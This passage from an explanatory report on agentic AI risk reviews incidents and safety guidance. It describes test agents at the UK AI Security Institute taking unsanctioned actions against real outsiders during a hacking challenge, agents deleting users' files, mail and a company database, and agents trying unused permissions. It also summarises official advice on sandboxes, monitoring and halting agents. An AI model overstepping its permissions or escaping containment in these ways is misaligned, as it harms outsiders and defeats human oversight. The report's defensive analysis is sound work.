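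Shelving the model worked as a safeguard because it kept the model away from customers' mailboxes and databases. But OpenAI itself made the decision, based on its own tests. Another developer with the same results could have released its model, and its customers might have had no way to know about those results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models when its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The incident is a rare case in this field where the total number of runs is known, so a failure rate can be calculated. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

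Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 5% to 14%. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because a hacking exercise rewards an agent for finding ways into systems, while an agent sorting invoices has little reason to look for any. The runs do show that an organisation whose job is to test dangerous behaviour can fail to contain its own agents. The quick response limited what the agents could do next but could not undo what they had already done to outsiders.

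### Official advice and what it requires

In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to limit agents' permissions and to consider whether they need an agent at all. Some repetitive tasks have less risky solutions, and an organisation may be able to drop a low-value process. In the harm formula, avoiding the use of an agent reduces the number of actions, which most other safeguards do not change. The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the partners, summarises the approach as deploying agents incrementally, with clear accountability, monitoring and human oversight.

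Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had sanctioned. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the main recommendations:

- Give each agent its own identity, with credentials that cover only its task and expire quickly.
- Block network connections by default and allow only those the agent needs.
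- Run higher-risk agents in a robust sandbox, and allow for the possibility that they will find a way out.
- Monitor agents in real time, with a named person responsible for them.
- Be able to halt an agent immediately.

The NCSC also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should make it easy for outsiders to tell where an agent's activity comes from, so that a supplier receiving strange orders knows whom to contact.

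The advice fits the documented failures well. A short-lived credential limited to its task would probably have protected PocketOS's data, and with a reliable way to halt the agent, Yue would not have had to run to the Mac mini. But the NCSC describes the advice as interim and is still working on formal guidance, while companies have already begun scaling agents.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* criticises existing security frameworks on different grounds, arguing that they mostly assume an attacker. Its examples are a guide by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and a Microsoft list of agent failures. No attacker was involved when agents deleted Baude's files, Yue's mail and PocketOS's database. The criticism doesn't apply to the NCSC's August advice, which explicitly covers unintended activity.

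None of this guidance is legally binding. Companies are bound mostly by older laws that apply whether or not they use AI. Nandakumara says that regulators and courts have consistently held organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. For example, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to a 2024 American Bar Association article cited by Rabanser and colleagues. Nandakumara also says that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

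Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies only after the damage is done, and only if someone makes a claim. A rental customer left without a car is unlikely to sue. Naming an accountable person helps more, because that person has a reason to ask what an agent can delete before it starts. Neither measure requires companies to use a sandbox, keep backups or limit an agent's permissions.

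### The case that safeguards are keeping up

One can reasonably argue against alarm, because the newest models break fewer rules and resist planted instructions better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would offset up to a 2.75-fold increase in attacks. Safeguards around the model have also improved. Claude Code's automated check blocks far more dangerous commands than its users did, Replit has separated its databases, and Railway has closed the gap through which PocketOS lost its data.

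Many failures also have familiar causes. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Delinea's survey supports this: IT leaders reported limiting agents to the permissions of the person who launches them, which may include privileges accumulated over years. If excess access is the main problem, companies can remove it without waiting for new research on agent safety, as security staff have urged them to do for decades.

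Agents try permissions that employees leave unused, as happened at PocketOS. An unnecessary permission therefore carries more expected harm when an agent has it, even if the agent is no more careless than the employee. Companies have failed for decades to eliminate unnecessary permissions, and they are unlikely to do so in the year they adopt agents.

Product safeguards have improved, but unevenly. Railway and Replit made their changes after customers had lost data, and each company's changes protect only its own customers. A business that uses agents with ten services depends on all ten suppliers having made similar changes.

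Large companies have probably extended their agents' authority faster than they have built controls over it. The evidence for this is fairly good, although most of it comes from companies that sell controls. A fair guess is that total harm is also rising, since the number of actions agents take may have multiplied several times while many companies still take hours to notice a mistake. This is much less certain, because nobody knows how far falling error rates have offset the growth in actions.

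Agent use has grown unevenly. Of all McKinsey's respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Most manufacturers can therefore still set spending limits, confirm deliveries with suppliers and test an agent on last year's orders before it places real ones. Many software companies now have to add such limits to agents their developers already use every day.
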